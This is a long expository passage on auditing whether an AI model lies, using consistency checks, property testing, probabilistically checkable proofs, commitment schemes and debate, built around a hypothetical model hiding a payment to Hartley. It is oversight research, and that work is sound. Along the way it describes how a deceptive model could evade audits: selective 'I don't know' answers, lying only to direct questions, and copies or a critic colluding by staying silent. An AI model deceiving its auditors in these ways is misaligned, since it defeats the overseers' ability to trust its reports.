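Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so using one for a second verdict could lead to many real contradictions being dismissed.

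Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to the auditor's. Nine models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong about 51 pairs, and in about half of these they saw a contradiction that wasn't there. That is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to remove false alarms by consulting more models. Some of the errors may be matters of interpretation, though, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and those people often disagreed.

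Shared errors can also hide contradictions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and that some are especially generous to models from their own company. The paper recommends measuring each judge's error rate separately for each model it assesses. The auditor could do this by mixing groups already known to be contradictory or consistent into the checks. A person could then read the 33 or so groups that the judge flagged.

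### Why a real contradiction doesn't prove a lie

A model may believe every statement in a confirmed contradiction. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, found that language models often answer inconsistently when a question combines facts with "not", "and" or "or". Contradictions in Wikipedia can arise because an editor relied on outdated information or didn't know what another article said. Two sources may also legitimately disagree, or describe the same thing at different levels of detail, according to He and colleagues.

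Even a very accurate model will make some mistakes in a large enough set. Suppose an honest model affirms 10,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. On average, ten will be false, and the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Suppose the accounts also contain ten honest mistakes as well as the lie about Hartley. If each of the 11 false statements is equally likely to have caused the contradiction the auditor finds, the probability that the lie caused it is one in 11.

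An honest model that knows its own error rate should also affirm that at least one of its 10,000 claims is false. This makes the set inconsistent, since the claims and the admission can't all be true. If the claims are logically independent, the full set is a minimal inconsistent subset with *k* = 10,001. The model could avoid the contradiction by insisting that it had made no mistakes, but that would be far less honest.

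This is the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain errors. The author has good reasons for each statement, and past corrections from readers are a good reason for the admission. Yet the author knows that these beliefs can't all be true. Makinson tentatively replied that each belief is rational but the set isn't. He acknowledged the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set, even though nothing is wrong with any of them individually.

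Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they know to be inconsistent. On that view, an honest model could have undetected contradictions, but the author in Makinson's example would still be irrational. In *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, Jacquette tries to remove the inconsistency by indexing the author's two claims differently. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and questions the step from believing each of several uncertain statements to believing all of them together.

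The disagreement matters less to the auditor when the model gives probabilities. A model can consistently give each claim a probability of 99.9% and the whole set a probability of 0.005%. The conflict appears only when the auditor requires a yes or no to every question, so counting a model's general admission of error as a sign of lying would be a mistake. A contradiction between two specific statements about Hartley is different, because admitting that errors are likely doesn't explain how both could be true.

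### How much should a contradiction raise suspicion?

The answer depends on how often both liars and honest models contradict themselves. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models are liars and that an audit finds a contradiction in 60% of liars and 30% of honest models. Among 1,000 models, the audit would find contradictions in 60 of the 100 liars and 270 of the 900 honest models.

| | Contradiction found | Clean audit | Total |
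|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest models | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 models with a contradiction, 60 are liars, so a contradiction raises the probability that a model is lying from 10% to 18%. A clean audit lowers it to 6%, since 40 of the 670 models with clean audits are liars. Neither result establishes whether a particular model is lying, even though liars are twice as likely as honest models to produce a contradiction.

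Finding a contradiction would be much more informative if fewer honest models contradicted themselves. If the auditor asked simpler questions and only 3% of honest models contradicted themselves, while the rate for liars stayed at 60%, a contradiction would raise the probability that a model is a liar to 69%.

More checks could have the opposite effect. Suppose a much larger audit found at least one contradiction in 99% of liars and 95% of honest models (again, invented rates). It would catch almost every liar, but finding a contradiction would raise the probability of lying only from 10% to 10.4%. An auditor who runs many checks should therefore consider the number and subject of the contradictions as well as whether any exist. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests, where a method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model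 is safe.

Real audits would need measured rates instead of invented ones. Kaur recommends trying a test on a model that certainly has the problem, which here would be one that researchers had trained to lie. The measured rate would still be too high if the audited model could recognise an audit and take more care to avoid contradicting itself.

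## When does a small sample reveal that the whole set cannot be true?

A set of affirmations can be badly inconsistent even when each one could be true on its own. Suppose a model affirms 100,000 rules about 10,000 invoices, such as "an odd number of invoices A, B and C are genuine", without saying which invoices are genuine. An auditor who checks the rules one at a time finds nothing wrong, even if 30,000 of them would have to be removed before the rest could all be true. The auditor has to use a solver to test whether a sample of the rules could all be true together. If they can't, the whole set is inconsistent. If they can, the auditor needs to know what that implies about the rules outside the sample.

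Property testing is the branch of computer science that studies such questions. Gishboliner and Shapira (2025), in *Polynomial Property Testing*, compare it to election polling, where the size of the sample depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of voters. A tester reads a small part of a large object and has to tell objects with some property from objects that are far from having it. For a set of rules, it must meet two conditions:

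- If all the rules can hold together, it accepts the set with probability at least 2/3.
- If the set is far from satisfiable, so that at least a fraction ε of the rules would have to go before the rest could hold, it rejects the set with probability at least 2/3.

A tester may accept or reject a set that is inconsistent but close to satisfiable. Some testers reject only when their sample contains a contradiction, so they never reject a satisfiable set. If each run of such a tester misses a set that is far from satisfiable at most 1/3 of the time, three independent runs all miss it at most 1/27 of the time.

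Whether a small sample is enough depends mainly on how many rules each statement appears in.

### When each statement appears in very many rules

In 2003 Noga Alon and Asaf Shapira proved that a sample of fixed size is enough for dense sets, in which a substantial share of all possible groups of statements have a rule. Their tester picks statements at random, collects every rule that involves only those statements, and uses a solver to check whether these rules can hold together. The number of statements it needs depends on ε, the number *r* of statements in each rule, and the number *a* of values each statement can take (two for true or false), but not on the number of statements in the set.

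The original bound was enormous. Christian Sohler reduced it in 2012, and *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas with Applications in Property Testing* (Blais and Seth, 2024) gave the first bound polynomial in *a*, *r* and 1/ε. The bound in *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) depends on the logarithm of *a* instead of *a* itself, but has much higher powers of *r* and 1/ε. The last column below gives the value of each bound for true-or-false statements, with three statements per rule and ε = 0.01. All the figures leave out constants, and the last two bounds also leave out some logarithmic factors.

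| Bound | Statements to sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and Shapira | 2^(*a*^(2*r*)) / ε² | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Sohler | *a*^(3*r*) / ε | 51,200 |
| Blais and Seth | *a* *r*³ / ε | 5,400 |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | *r*¹² (log *a*)² / ε⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Even 5,400 could exceed 10,000 once the missing factors are included, so these results are more useful for sets of millions of statements. In the example, the 2026 bound becomes smaller than Blais and Seth's only when each statement can take around 10²⁰ values. But Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that in a sample of about *r*¹² (log *a*)² / ε⁶ statements, the best score any assignment of values can achieve is on average within ε of the best score for the whole set. An auditor who expects some honest mistakes could use this to estimate how inconsistent a set is, which a plain test doesn't show.

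The proof also shows why density helps. An assignment of true and false that breaks many rules in the whole set will almost certainly break some in the sample. But 10,000 statements have 2^10,000 possible assignments, and one might fit the sample by luck. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore guess values for a small group of "seed" statements first. In a dense set, every other statement shares many rules with the seeds, so the seeds' values indicate which value suits it best. The number of assignments to consider then depends on the number of seeds instead of the number of statements.

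Real accounts are very unlikely to contain this many rules. Bernasconi and colleagues call a set far from satisfiable if at least ε*n*^*r* rules would have to be removed to make it satisfiable, where *n* is the number of statements and *r* is the number of statements in each rule. For three-statement rules over 10,000 statements and ε = 0.01, that is ten billion rules. Blais and Seth count each group of three statements once, regardless of order, which lowers the figure to about 1.7 billion, but the average statement would still have to appear in about 500,000 rules.

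Deleting all 100,000 rules about invoices would remove only 0.00006% of the 167 billion possible rules, so by this measure the set is almost satisfiable however contradictory it is. Gishboliner and Shapira similarly point out that a dense-case tester can't distinguish a network with few links from one with none. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't solve the problem, because for an ε of 0.00006%, Blais and Seth's formula gives a sample size of 90 million statements, and there are only 10,000.

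### When each statement appears in only a few rules

For sparse sets, researchers use a different measure. Each statement appears in at most *d* rules, and the set is far from satisfiable if at least ε*dn* rules must be removed to make it satisfiable. With 10,000 statements, 30 rules per statement and ε = 0.01, that is 3,000 rules instead of ten billion. The tester reads the set by naming a statement and receiving a rule that involves it.

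Under this measure, the number of rules a tester has to read depends on the kind of rule. *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) collects the known results and adds a general one.

| Kind of rule | Example | Rules to read | Solving the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn rules | If A and B are true, C is true | A fixed number | Fast |
| 2SAT | A is true or B is false | At least about √*n* | Fast |
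| Parity equations | An odd number of A, B and C are true | About *n* | Fast |
| 3SAT | A is true, or B is true, or C is false | About *n* | NP-complete |
| 3-colouring | These two directors work in different offices (there are three offices) | About *n* | NP-complete |

According to Fei, Yuichi Yoshida proved the results for Horn rules and 2SAT in 2011. The last three results, for 3-colouring, 3SAT and parity equations, come from *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs* (Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, 2002). This was the first paper to show that testers for sparse sets sometimes have to read a constant fraction of the set. They have to do so for all three problems when ε is small enough and *d* is large enough.

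Horn rules are easier to test because, when many of them must be deleted to make the set consistent, some contradictions must follow from short chains of reasoning. Suppose that at least 10% of the rules must be deleted, and that a computer works in rounds as before, adding whatever follows from the known facts. Each rule can add a new conclusion in only one round, so in at least one of the first 20 rounds, no more than 5% of the rules add anything new. If we delete those rules, the process stops there. The only rules still broken are prohibitions, such as "A and B are not both true", where both statements followed from the facts within 20 rounds. These broken prohibitions must make up at least 5% of all the rules, since otherwise we could delete them too and make the set consistent by removing fewer than 10%.

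A random rule therefore has at least a 5% chance of exposing a contradiction if the auditor traces the reasoning behind it back up to 20 steps. The number of rules involved has a limit that doesn't depend on *n*, but it can be very large. If three rules lead to each statement and each rule has two conditions, 20 steps could in theory involve about 4 × 10¹⁵ statements. Short chains need far less work, and the contradiction about Hartley takes only one step.

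With some two-statement rules, the auditor finds a contradiction only when a chain of rules returns to a statement already in the chain, as in the odd rings of invoices described earlier. Yoshida (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Query Complexity for Testing Bounded-Degree CSPs*, uses the birthday paradox to explain why finding such a contradiction takes about √*n* reads. Two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. If the auditor draws invoices at random from 10,000, the first repeat will probably come within about 120 draws. Before then, the rules the auditor has read are unlikely to form a loop.

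The auditor learns much less from a loop when each rule involves three statements. If exactly one of A and B is genuine, knowing whether A is genuine determines whether B is. But if an odd number of A, B and C are genuine, knowing whether A is genuine still leaves two possibilities for B and C.

### Why every small part can look consistent

Suppose a model affirms four claims about six invoices:

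1. An odd number of A, B and C are genuine.
2. An even number of A, D and E are genuine.
3. An even number of B, D and F are genuine.
4. An even number of C, E and F are genuine.

Each invoice appears in exactly two claims, so adding up the number of genuine invoices in all four claims counts each one twice and gives an even total. But one odd number and three even numbers (zero counts as even) add up to an odd total, so the claims can't all be true.

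Any three of them can be true. If we leave out claim 4, invoice C appears only in claim 1. We can choose C to make claim 1 true whatever A and B are, so we can set that claim aside. Of the remaining two claims, E appears only in claim 2, so we can set claim 2 aside too. That leaves claim 3, which is true if B, D and F are all forged. We then put the other claims back in reverse order: claim 2 is true if A and E are also forged, and claim 1 is then true if C is genuine.

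This procedure, called peeling, works if, at each step, some remaining claim has an invoice that appears in no other remaining claim. It can't start on all four claims, because every invoice appears in two of them.

Random parity equations produce the same effect on a large scale. Take the 10,000 invoices and write 100,000 equations, each on three invoices chosen at random, so that every invoice appears in 30 of them. Then decide whether each equation says "odd" or "even" in one of two ways:

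- **Satisfiable set:** choose at random which invoices are genuine, then write the correct answer for each equation.
- **Impossible set:** toss a coin for each equation.

In the impossible set, any given choice of genuine invoices satisfies each equation with probability 1/2. By a standard inequality, the probability that it satisfies at least 70% of the 100,000 equations is at most e^(−8,000). There are 2^10,000 possible choices, or about e^6,931, so the probability that any of them reaches 70% is at most e^(−1,069). Almost certainly, then, at least 30,000 equations would have to be removed to make the rest consistent. With a million equations, the same calculation shows that almost certainly no choice satisfies more than 56%.

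Suppose the auditor reads a random 5,000 of the 100,000 equations. Each invoice appears in 1.5 of them on average, and many appear in only one. If the auditor peels off equations in rounds, removing every equation that can go in each round, the expected numbers are approximately as follows.

| Round | Equations left |
|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 310 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 |
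| 6 | 0 |

So the sample is almost certainly consistent, even if it comes from the impossible set. The auditor can't find a statistical clue in the pattern of odd and even answers either. When we put the equations back in reverse order, each one contains an invoice that hasn't appeared yet. In the satisfiable set, that invoice is as likely to be genuine as forged, so the equation's answer is as likely to be odd as even, whatever the other answers are. The answers therefore look like coin tosses whichever set the sample comes from, and the auditor can do no better than guess.

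Reading 10,020 equations would almost always be enough to reveal the contradiction. With 10,000 invoices, at most 10,000 equations can be independent, so the answers to at least 20 would follow from the others. In the impossible set, each of those 20 answers matches what the others imply with probability 1/2, so the sample would be consistent less than once in a million times. Somewhere between 5,000 and 10,020 equations, a random sample goes from revealing nothing to revealing the contradiction almost every time.

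Bogdanov and colleagues proved that choosing equations that share invoices doesn't help an auditor who reads only a small enough fraction of a large enough set. When each invoice appears in a fixed number of random equations, any small group of *s* invoices almost certainly contains fewer than 2*s*/3 equations. Those equations have fewer than 2*s* places for invoices, so some invoice must appear only once, and peeling can start.

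In Fei's version of the proof, the fraction is only one millionth divided by *d*². For *d* = 30, there must be billions of statements before the theorem guarantees that even one equation is uninformative. For 10,000 invoices, the calculation for random samples is a better guide, though it doesn't rule out a cleverer choice of equations.

### From parity equations to other rules

The result for 3SAT follows from the one for parity equations, because four 3SAT rules can replace each equation. Three invoices have eight combinations of genuine and forged. An equation excludes four of them, and each 3SAT rule excludes one. If an assignment breaks half of the equations, it also breaks at least one in eight of the new rules. An assignment chosen by coin tosses breaks one in eight on average. A tester that reads only a small part of the set can't reliably distinguish a set whose rules can all hold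 from one where no assignment does much better than coin tosses.

For 3-colouring, Bogdanov and colleagues use a similar peeling argument. Suppose a model makes many claims of the form "these two employees work in different offices", and there are three offices. If an employee appears in at most two claims, there is always an office left for them that the employees in those claims don't use, so we can set that employee aside. A contradiction therefore needs a group of employees who each appear in at least three claims within the group. Random sparse sets of claims almost certainly contain no small group like this, even when nearly a third of the claims would have to be removed to make the set consistent.

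Fei's theorem covers many more kinds of rules at once. It uses a procedure that looks for contradictions in small groups:

1. Take every group of, say, five statements and list the combinations of values that the rules within the group allow.
2. Delete any combination that doesn't fit with what is left in an overlapping group.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. If some group has no combinations left, the set is inconsistent.

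A kind of rule has bounded width if, for some fixed group size, this procedure finds every inconsistency. Horn rules and 2SAT have bounded width, but parity equations don't, because no fixed size is enough for them. Fei proves that for every kind of rule with unbounded width, some sparse sets require a tester to read a number of rules proportional to *n*. The proof builds small combinations of rules that act like parity equations, or like similar equations with more than two values, so a tester that needed fewer reads would also work for the equations. Bounded-width rules have fast solvers, so the theorem applies to every kind of rule known to be NP-hard. Whether all bounded-width rules have testers that read only a small part of the set is still open.

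These limits don't depend on the unproven assumption that P differs from NP, because they concern how many rules a tester reads and hold even if it has unlimited computing time. If someone discovered a fast method for SAT, 5,000 equations from the impossible set would still look random. Parity equations are already easy to solve once the tester has read them all, since a computer can eliminate one variable at a time, as in school algebra.

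For true-or-false statements, reading a number of rules proportional to *n* is always enough. If at least 10% of the rules would have to be removed to make the set consistent, any particular assignment satisfies *m* random rules with probability at most 0.9^*m*. With 10,000 statements there are 2^10,000 assignments, and a random sample of about 66,000 rules leaves at most a 5% chance that any of them satisfies the whole sample. A computer can read 66,000 written rules in moments, though determining whether any assignment satisfies them all may take much longer. Reading is the main burden when the auditor has to get each rule by questioning the model or paying a judge. If the model had also stated which invoices were genuine, nine random equations from the impossible set would have a 96% chance of including at least one that its answers violate.

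### Which case do a model's affirmations resemble?

Sets of model affirmations are probably much closer to the sparse case. The graphs in REFLEX, for example, had far fewer constraints than nodes. In BeliefBank, even if every rule applied to every animal and plant, there would be only about 222,000 links among 78 million pairs of sentences. BeliefBank would also become less dense as it grew. Doubling the number of animals and plants would double both the sentences and the links, but a sentence about dogs would have no more links than before. In a dense set, the number of links per sentence has to grow with the set. In a related argument, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that sparse networks are more likely to arise where such fast tests would be useful.

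Accounts don't fit the sparse model perfectly either. A supplier's address may matter to only a few other statements, but a bank's opening date may limit thousands of payments, and a yearly total may depend on all of them. An auditor should read all such central statements instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

The lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that some sets defeat every tester that reads too little, but not that ordinary sets do. Rules about invoices rarely involve random parity equations, and many everyday rules are Horn rules, for which the results are much better. But the guarantee for Horn rules no longer applies once a set can also include even a few rules that leave alternatives open, such as one saying that a payment went to one of three suppliers.

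Most single lies fall outside all of these guarantees, even the favourable ones. If the model withdraws the one statement about Hartley, the accounts become consistent again. That statement is 0.001% of a set of 100,000 rules and statements. With ε = 1%, the guarantee applies only if at least 1,000 of them would have to be removed, so a tester may accept the accounts.

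## Does it help to make the model answer everything or prove consistency?

The 100,000 equations about invoices were hard to test because the model never labeled each invoice "genuine" or "forged". If it must label all 10,000 invoices before the checking starts, its labels will break at least 30% of the equations in the impossible set, so checking a handful of equations at random will probably reveal the inconsistency.

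The same approach works for any set of known constraints that is far from satisfiable, meaning that at least a fraction ε of the constraints must be removed before the rest can all hold together. Every complete set of answers breaks at least that fraction, because removing the constraints it breaks leaves a set that the answers satisfy.

A random constraint therefore fails with probability at least ε. The auditor needs at most 1/ε tries on average to find a failure, and about 3/ε for a 95% chance of finding one. The model, rather than the auditor, now has to do the hard work of finding answers that fit together.

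An honest model may not be able to answer everything consistently. If it doesn't know the status of 500 invoices and has to guess, its guesses may break constraints even though it never lied. The auditor could allow "I don't know", but a liar could then give that answer for the statements that would expose it.

### One broken constraint in 10,000

Complete answers help much less when a set is inconsistent but almost satisfiable. Suppose 10,000 invoices form a ring. In each of 9,999 neighbouring pairs, exactly one invoice must be genuine. In the last pair, both must be genuine or both forged. Like the odd rings described earlier, this ring is inconsistent because it requires an odd number of switches between genuine and forged. But a model that alternates its answers breaks only one constraint. An auditor who checks 3,000 different constraints finds the broken one 30% of the time, and needs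 to check 9,500 for a 95% chance.

A running balance has the same weakness. If each of 10,000 lines in a ledger adds one payment to the previous balance, a model can hide £40,000 by getting one addition wrong and the rest right. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, similarly notes that the standard way of translating other problems into SAT describes a computation step by step, and that it is always easy to satisfy every rule except one.

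Many answers can also be wrong when only one constraint is broken. Suppose 10,000 invoices form a chain in which each has the same status as the next, and the model calls the first 5,000 genuine and the rest forged. Only one constraint fails, but 5,000 answers would have to change. An auditor who has read all the constraints can deduce that any two invoices must have the same status, so comparing two at random reveals the inconsistency half the time. *Testing Assignments to Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Chen, Valeriote and Yoshida, 2016) classifies which kinds of constraint allow such a test with a fixed number of questions. "Same status" and "exactly one is genuine" do, but "if A is genuine, B is genuine" doesn't, and three-invoice parity equations require a number of questions proportional to the size of the set.

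### Spreading an error over the whole proof

Probabilistically checkable proofs require the model to write its answers in a longer, encoded form, in which any inconsistency must show up in many places instead of breaking just one constraint.

They rely on the PCP theorem, which several groups of computer scientists established in the early 1990s. A computer can quickly rewrite any set of SAT rules as a new set. If the original rules can all hold, so can the new ones. If they can't, every choice of values breaks at least a fixed fraction of the new rules, and that fraction doesn't shrink as the set grows. According to *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Stade, 2026), the fraction can be anything below one in eight when each rule has three variables. It can't be higher, because choosing the values by coin toss breaks only one in eight rules on average.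 If the fraction is 12%, the auditor can check 24 random rules, reading at most 72 true-or-false values, and have a 95% chance of catching any false claim of consistency.

Rewriting the constraints can raise the share that are broken from one in 10,000 to 12%. *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) describes a crude way to raise this share, which is to turn every possible bundle of old constraints into a new constraint that fails if any of them fails. In the ring, a bundle of 100 random constraints fails about 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a single constraint. But there are 10,000^100 such bundles, and the auditor has to read 100 constraints to check one, so bundling saves the auditor no work.

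Irit Dinur found a way to do this in small steps. Her method first arranges the network of rules so that a random path through it soon becomes equally likely to be anywhere. It then bundles only rules that lie along a short path, and rewrites each bundle as a group of small rules. Each round at least doubles the fraction of broken rules, up to a fixed limit, while the set grows only by a constant factor. Seven doublings would raise the fraction from 0.01% to 1.28%.

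### The linearity test

The rewriting step needs an encoding that turns a small difference between two sets of answers into a large one. In a standard encoding, the model answers questions about groups of invoices instead of single ones. For every possible group, it must say whether the number of genuine invoices is odd.

Write *f*(*x*) for the answer about group *x*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and write *x* + *y* for the invoices that are in exactly one of the groups *x* and *y*. If the answers come from a fixed list of genuine invoices, then

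*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The left side counts invoices in both groups twice, which makes no difference to whether the total is odd. For example, if A and C are genuine and B is forged, the answer is 1 for {A, B}, 1 for {B, C} and 0 for {A, C}. Mathematicians call a function linear if it obeys this equation for all groups.

If two lists of genuine invoices differ by even one invoice, their answers differ for exactly half of the groups. A liar might not answer from any list, so the auditor has to test for that. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed choosing *x* and *y* at random, asking for *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*), and rejecting unless *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) (mod 2), which always holds when the answers come from a fixed list.

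Let δ be the distance of *f* from linear, the smallest fraction of its answers that must change to make it linear. The test rejects with probability at least δ. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the following short proof by Bellare and colleagues.

1. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 when *f*(*x*) = 0 and −1 when *f*(*x*) = 1. The test passes when *F*(*x*)*F*(*y*)*F*(*x* + *y*) is 1 and fails when it is −1, so the probability of passing is ½ + ½ × (the average of this product).
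2. For each possible list *S* of genuine invoices, let χ_S(*x*) be the answer that *S* would give, also written as 1 or −1. Let *c*_S be the average of *F*(*x*)χ_S(*x*) over all groups. If *f* disagrees with *S* on a fraction *d* of the groups, *c*_S = 1 − 2*d*. The closest list disagrees on a fraction δ, so the largest *c*_S is 1 − 2δ.
3. *F* equals the sum of *c*_S χ_S over all lists. Substitute this sum into the product in step 1. Any two different lists agree on exactly half of the groups, so the terms that mix them average to zero, and the average of the product is the sum of the cubes *c*_S³.
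4. The squares *c*_S² add up to 1, because *F*(*x*)² is always 1. The sum of the cubes is therefore at most the largest *c*_S, which is 1 − 2δ.
5. The probability of passing is at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

If 10% of the answers would have to change, 29 tests (87 questions) have a 95% chance of at least one rejection.

The auditor can also recover a particular answer from a table that is partly wrong. To find the answer for group *x*, the auditor picks a random group *r* and adds *f*(*r*) and *f*(*x* + *r*). Both *r* and *x* + *r* are uniformly random on their own, so if at most 5% of the table is wrong, both answers are right at least 90% of the time. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls this self-correction. Falsifying one important answer doesn't help a liar, because the auditor can reconstruct it without asking for it.

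With these tools, the auditor can expose the single broken constraint in the ring. The auditor tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 constraints and adds together the ones that come up heads. The sum is a single claim about whether the number of genuine invoices in some group of about 5,000 is odd or even. If the list behind the model's answers breaks even one constraint, this claim is false half the time, because the coin for that constraint decides whether the claim is true.

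The whole procedure takes 189 questions. If more than 5% of the table would have to change to make it linear, 59 linearity tests have a 95% chance of detecting this. If 5% or less would have to change, each random sum has at least a 40% chance of failing, after allowing for errors in self-correction, so six sums have a 95% chance of exposing the broken constraint. Checking 3,000 plain constraints had a 30% chance of exposing it.

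Nobody could write out this table, because 10,000 invoices form 2^10,000 groups. Rules that use "and" and "or" also need a second table about pairs of statements. One option is to use a shorter construction. Dinur's method, as Stade explains, applies the encoding only to small pieces of the problem, so the encoding's length matters much less. Another option is to have the model work out each answer when the auditor asks for it, but this makes it harder to ensure that the answers were fixed in advance.

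### Holding the model to its answers

All of these guarantees depend on commitment. Without it, the model could give answers that satisfy whichever constraint in the ring came up.

Cryptography makes it possible to commit to a written table with one short string. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a Merkle hash, which relies on a function that turns any text into a short string. Finding two texts with the same string is infeasible. Software computes a string for each of the 10,000 answers, then repeatedly combines the strings in pairs until only one is left, which it gives to the auditor. To reveal an answer later, it supplies that answer and 14 of the intermediate strings, and the auditor checks that they lead to the same final string. A changed answer would almost certainly fail this check.

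When the model answers live questions, the auditor can question copies that cannot communicate with each other. Complexity theorists call this a multi-prover proof. Suppose the auditor picks a random equation from the impossible set, asks one copy about all three invoices in it, and asks a second copy about only one of the three, chosen at random. The second copy doesn't know which equation the auditor picked, so its answers amount to a fixed list, which must break at least 30% of the equations.

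When the auditor picks one of those equations, the first copy can satisfy it only by disagreeing with the second copy's list about at least one invoice. There is at least a one in three chance that the auditor asked about such an invoice. Each round therefore catches the model at least 10% of the time, and 29 rounds with fresh copies have at least a 95% chance of catching it.

An auditor can easily question separate copies of a language model by running the same model several times or deleting the earlier messages before each question, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests. This stops a copy from adjusting its answers to fit earlier questions. But honest copies may disagree because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would have to remove that randomness or accept some false alarms. Copies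 of a dishonest model can also tell the same false story without communicating, since they had the same training.

Commitment and encoding also penalize honest models for their mistakes. If a model makes one honest mistake that contradicts something else it affirms, an auditor spot-checking plain answers would probably miss it, but the encoding would make it as easy to detect as a lie.

### Giving a second model the job of searching

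The error doesn't need to be spread out if a second model can find the broken constraint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed this idea as doubly-efficient debate. One model writes out a complete argument for its answer, a second model, the critic, flags one step as wrong, and a verifier checks only that step. In the ring, the first model would list its answers and go through all 10,000 constraints, the critic would name the broken one, and the verifier would find the contradiction with a single check.

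Their theorem concerns problems that would take *T* steps to solve, some of which may involve asking a human for a judgement. It guarantees a debate with the following resource requirements, ignoring constant factors, where *l* is the length of a question to the human.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Work for each model | *T* log *T* |
| Work for the verifier | *l* log *T* |
| Human judgements | A fixed number, whatever the value of *T* |

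In this version, where the human always gives the same answer to the same question, the side arguing for the correct answer can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorem uses a method of questioning copies separately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. The first model can also propose a solution, such as a list of genuine invoices, and then argue that it is correct.

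A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. For questions on which people disagree, the first model has to predict what share of people would give each answer. If the critic disputes a prediction, the verifier polls people about that step. The number of people depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in their judgements. The formula in the paper gives about 20 million people even when this sensitivity is a modest 1. The proof wasn't designed to keep its constants small, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, but the theorem is still a long way from giving a practical number of judgements.

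Debate also needs a critic that will look for the error and can find it. A critic that is another copy of the lying model might stay silent, and even an honest one might face an argument designed to make its flaw too hard to find. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. The theorem does not require equal ability, since the honest side can beat a much stronger opponent, but it assumes that the honest model can predict human judgements accurately. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether cross-examination and ideas from multi-prover proofs can improve newer forms of debate.

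### Why ordinary language is different

Probabilistically checkable proofs work by rewriting precise rules, but a human judge's standard for contradiction isn't written as a formula. A judge can say whether two sentences about Hartley contradict each other. But checking the encoded proof involves combinations of constraints, such as the sum of 5,000 of them. When the constraints exist only as someone's reading of the prose, such a combination may not correspond to any sentence a judge could assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box like this judge. Debate avoids the problem because the judge sees only one ordinary step of the argument.

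Chen and colleagues show that a single model can sometimes prove its result without a critic, even when the computation depends on a judge. The result has to be robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the judge's verdicts were wrong. The model commits to all the verdicts with a Merkle hash and proves that its result follows from them, and the auditor then checks 2/ε verdicts at random. With ε = 1%, the auditor checks 200 verdicts, and if more than 1% of the committed verdicts are wrong, it misses this at most 13.5% of the time.

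Consistency isn't robust. If the accounts contain a single contradictory pair, one false verdict among almost 50 million is enough to make them appear consistent. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for all computations. These methods fail when the result depends on every verdict being right, because the auditor would then have to check them all. For ordinary prose, the auditor can only spot-check verdicts at random, which gives a limited guarantee.

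### Asking about one fact in many ways

Chen and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make some tasks robust. They leave the question of which real tasks would qualify to later work. Rephrasing may correct a judge's occasional errors, but it is a poor substitute for the encoding when the model is lying. "Did Hartley receive £40,000?" and "Was £40,000 paid to Hartley?" obviously concern the same fact, so a liar can give the same false answer to both. Self-correction works because neither of its two questions, taken alone, reveals which fact the auditor wants to know.

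Accounts offer a closer substitute because a total is the sum of individual payments. The auditor could choose a random half of the other suppliers, ask one copy of the model for the total paid to them in March, and ask another copy for the total paid to the same suppliers plus Hartley. The difference should be the payment to Hartley. A model that lies only when someone asks about Hartley directly, and otherwise calculates from the true records, would reveal that Hartley received nothing. For facts that can't be summed, such as why the company chose a supplier, the auditor would find it much harder to write questions that hide what is being checked but still determine the answer.

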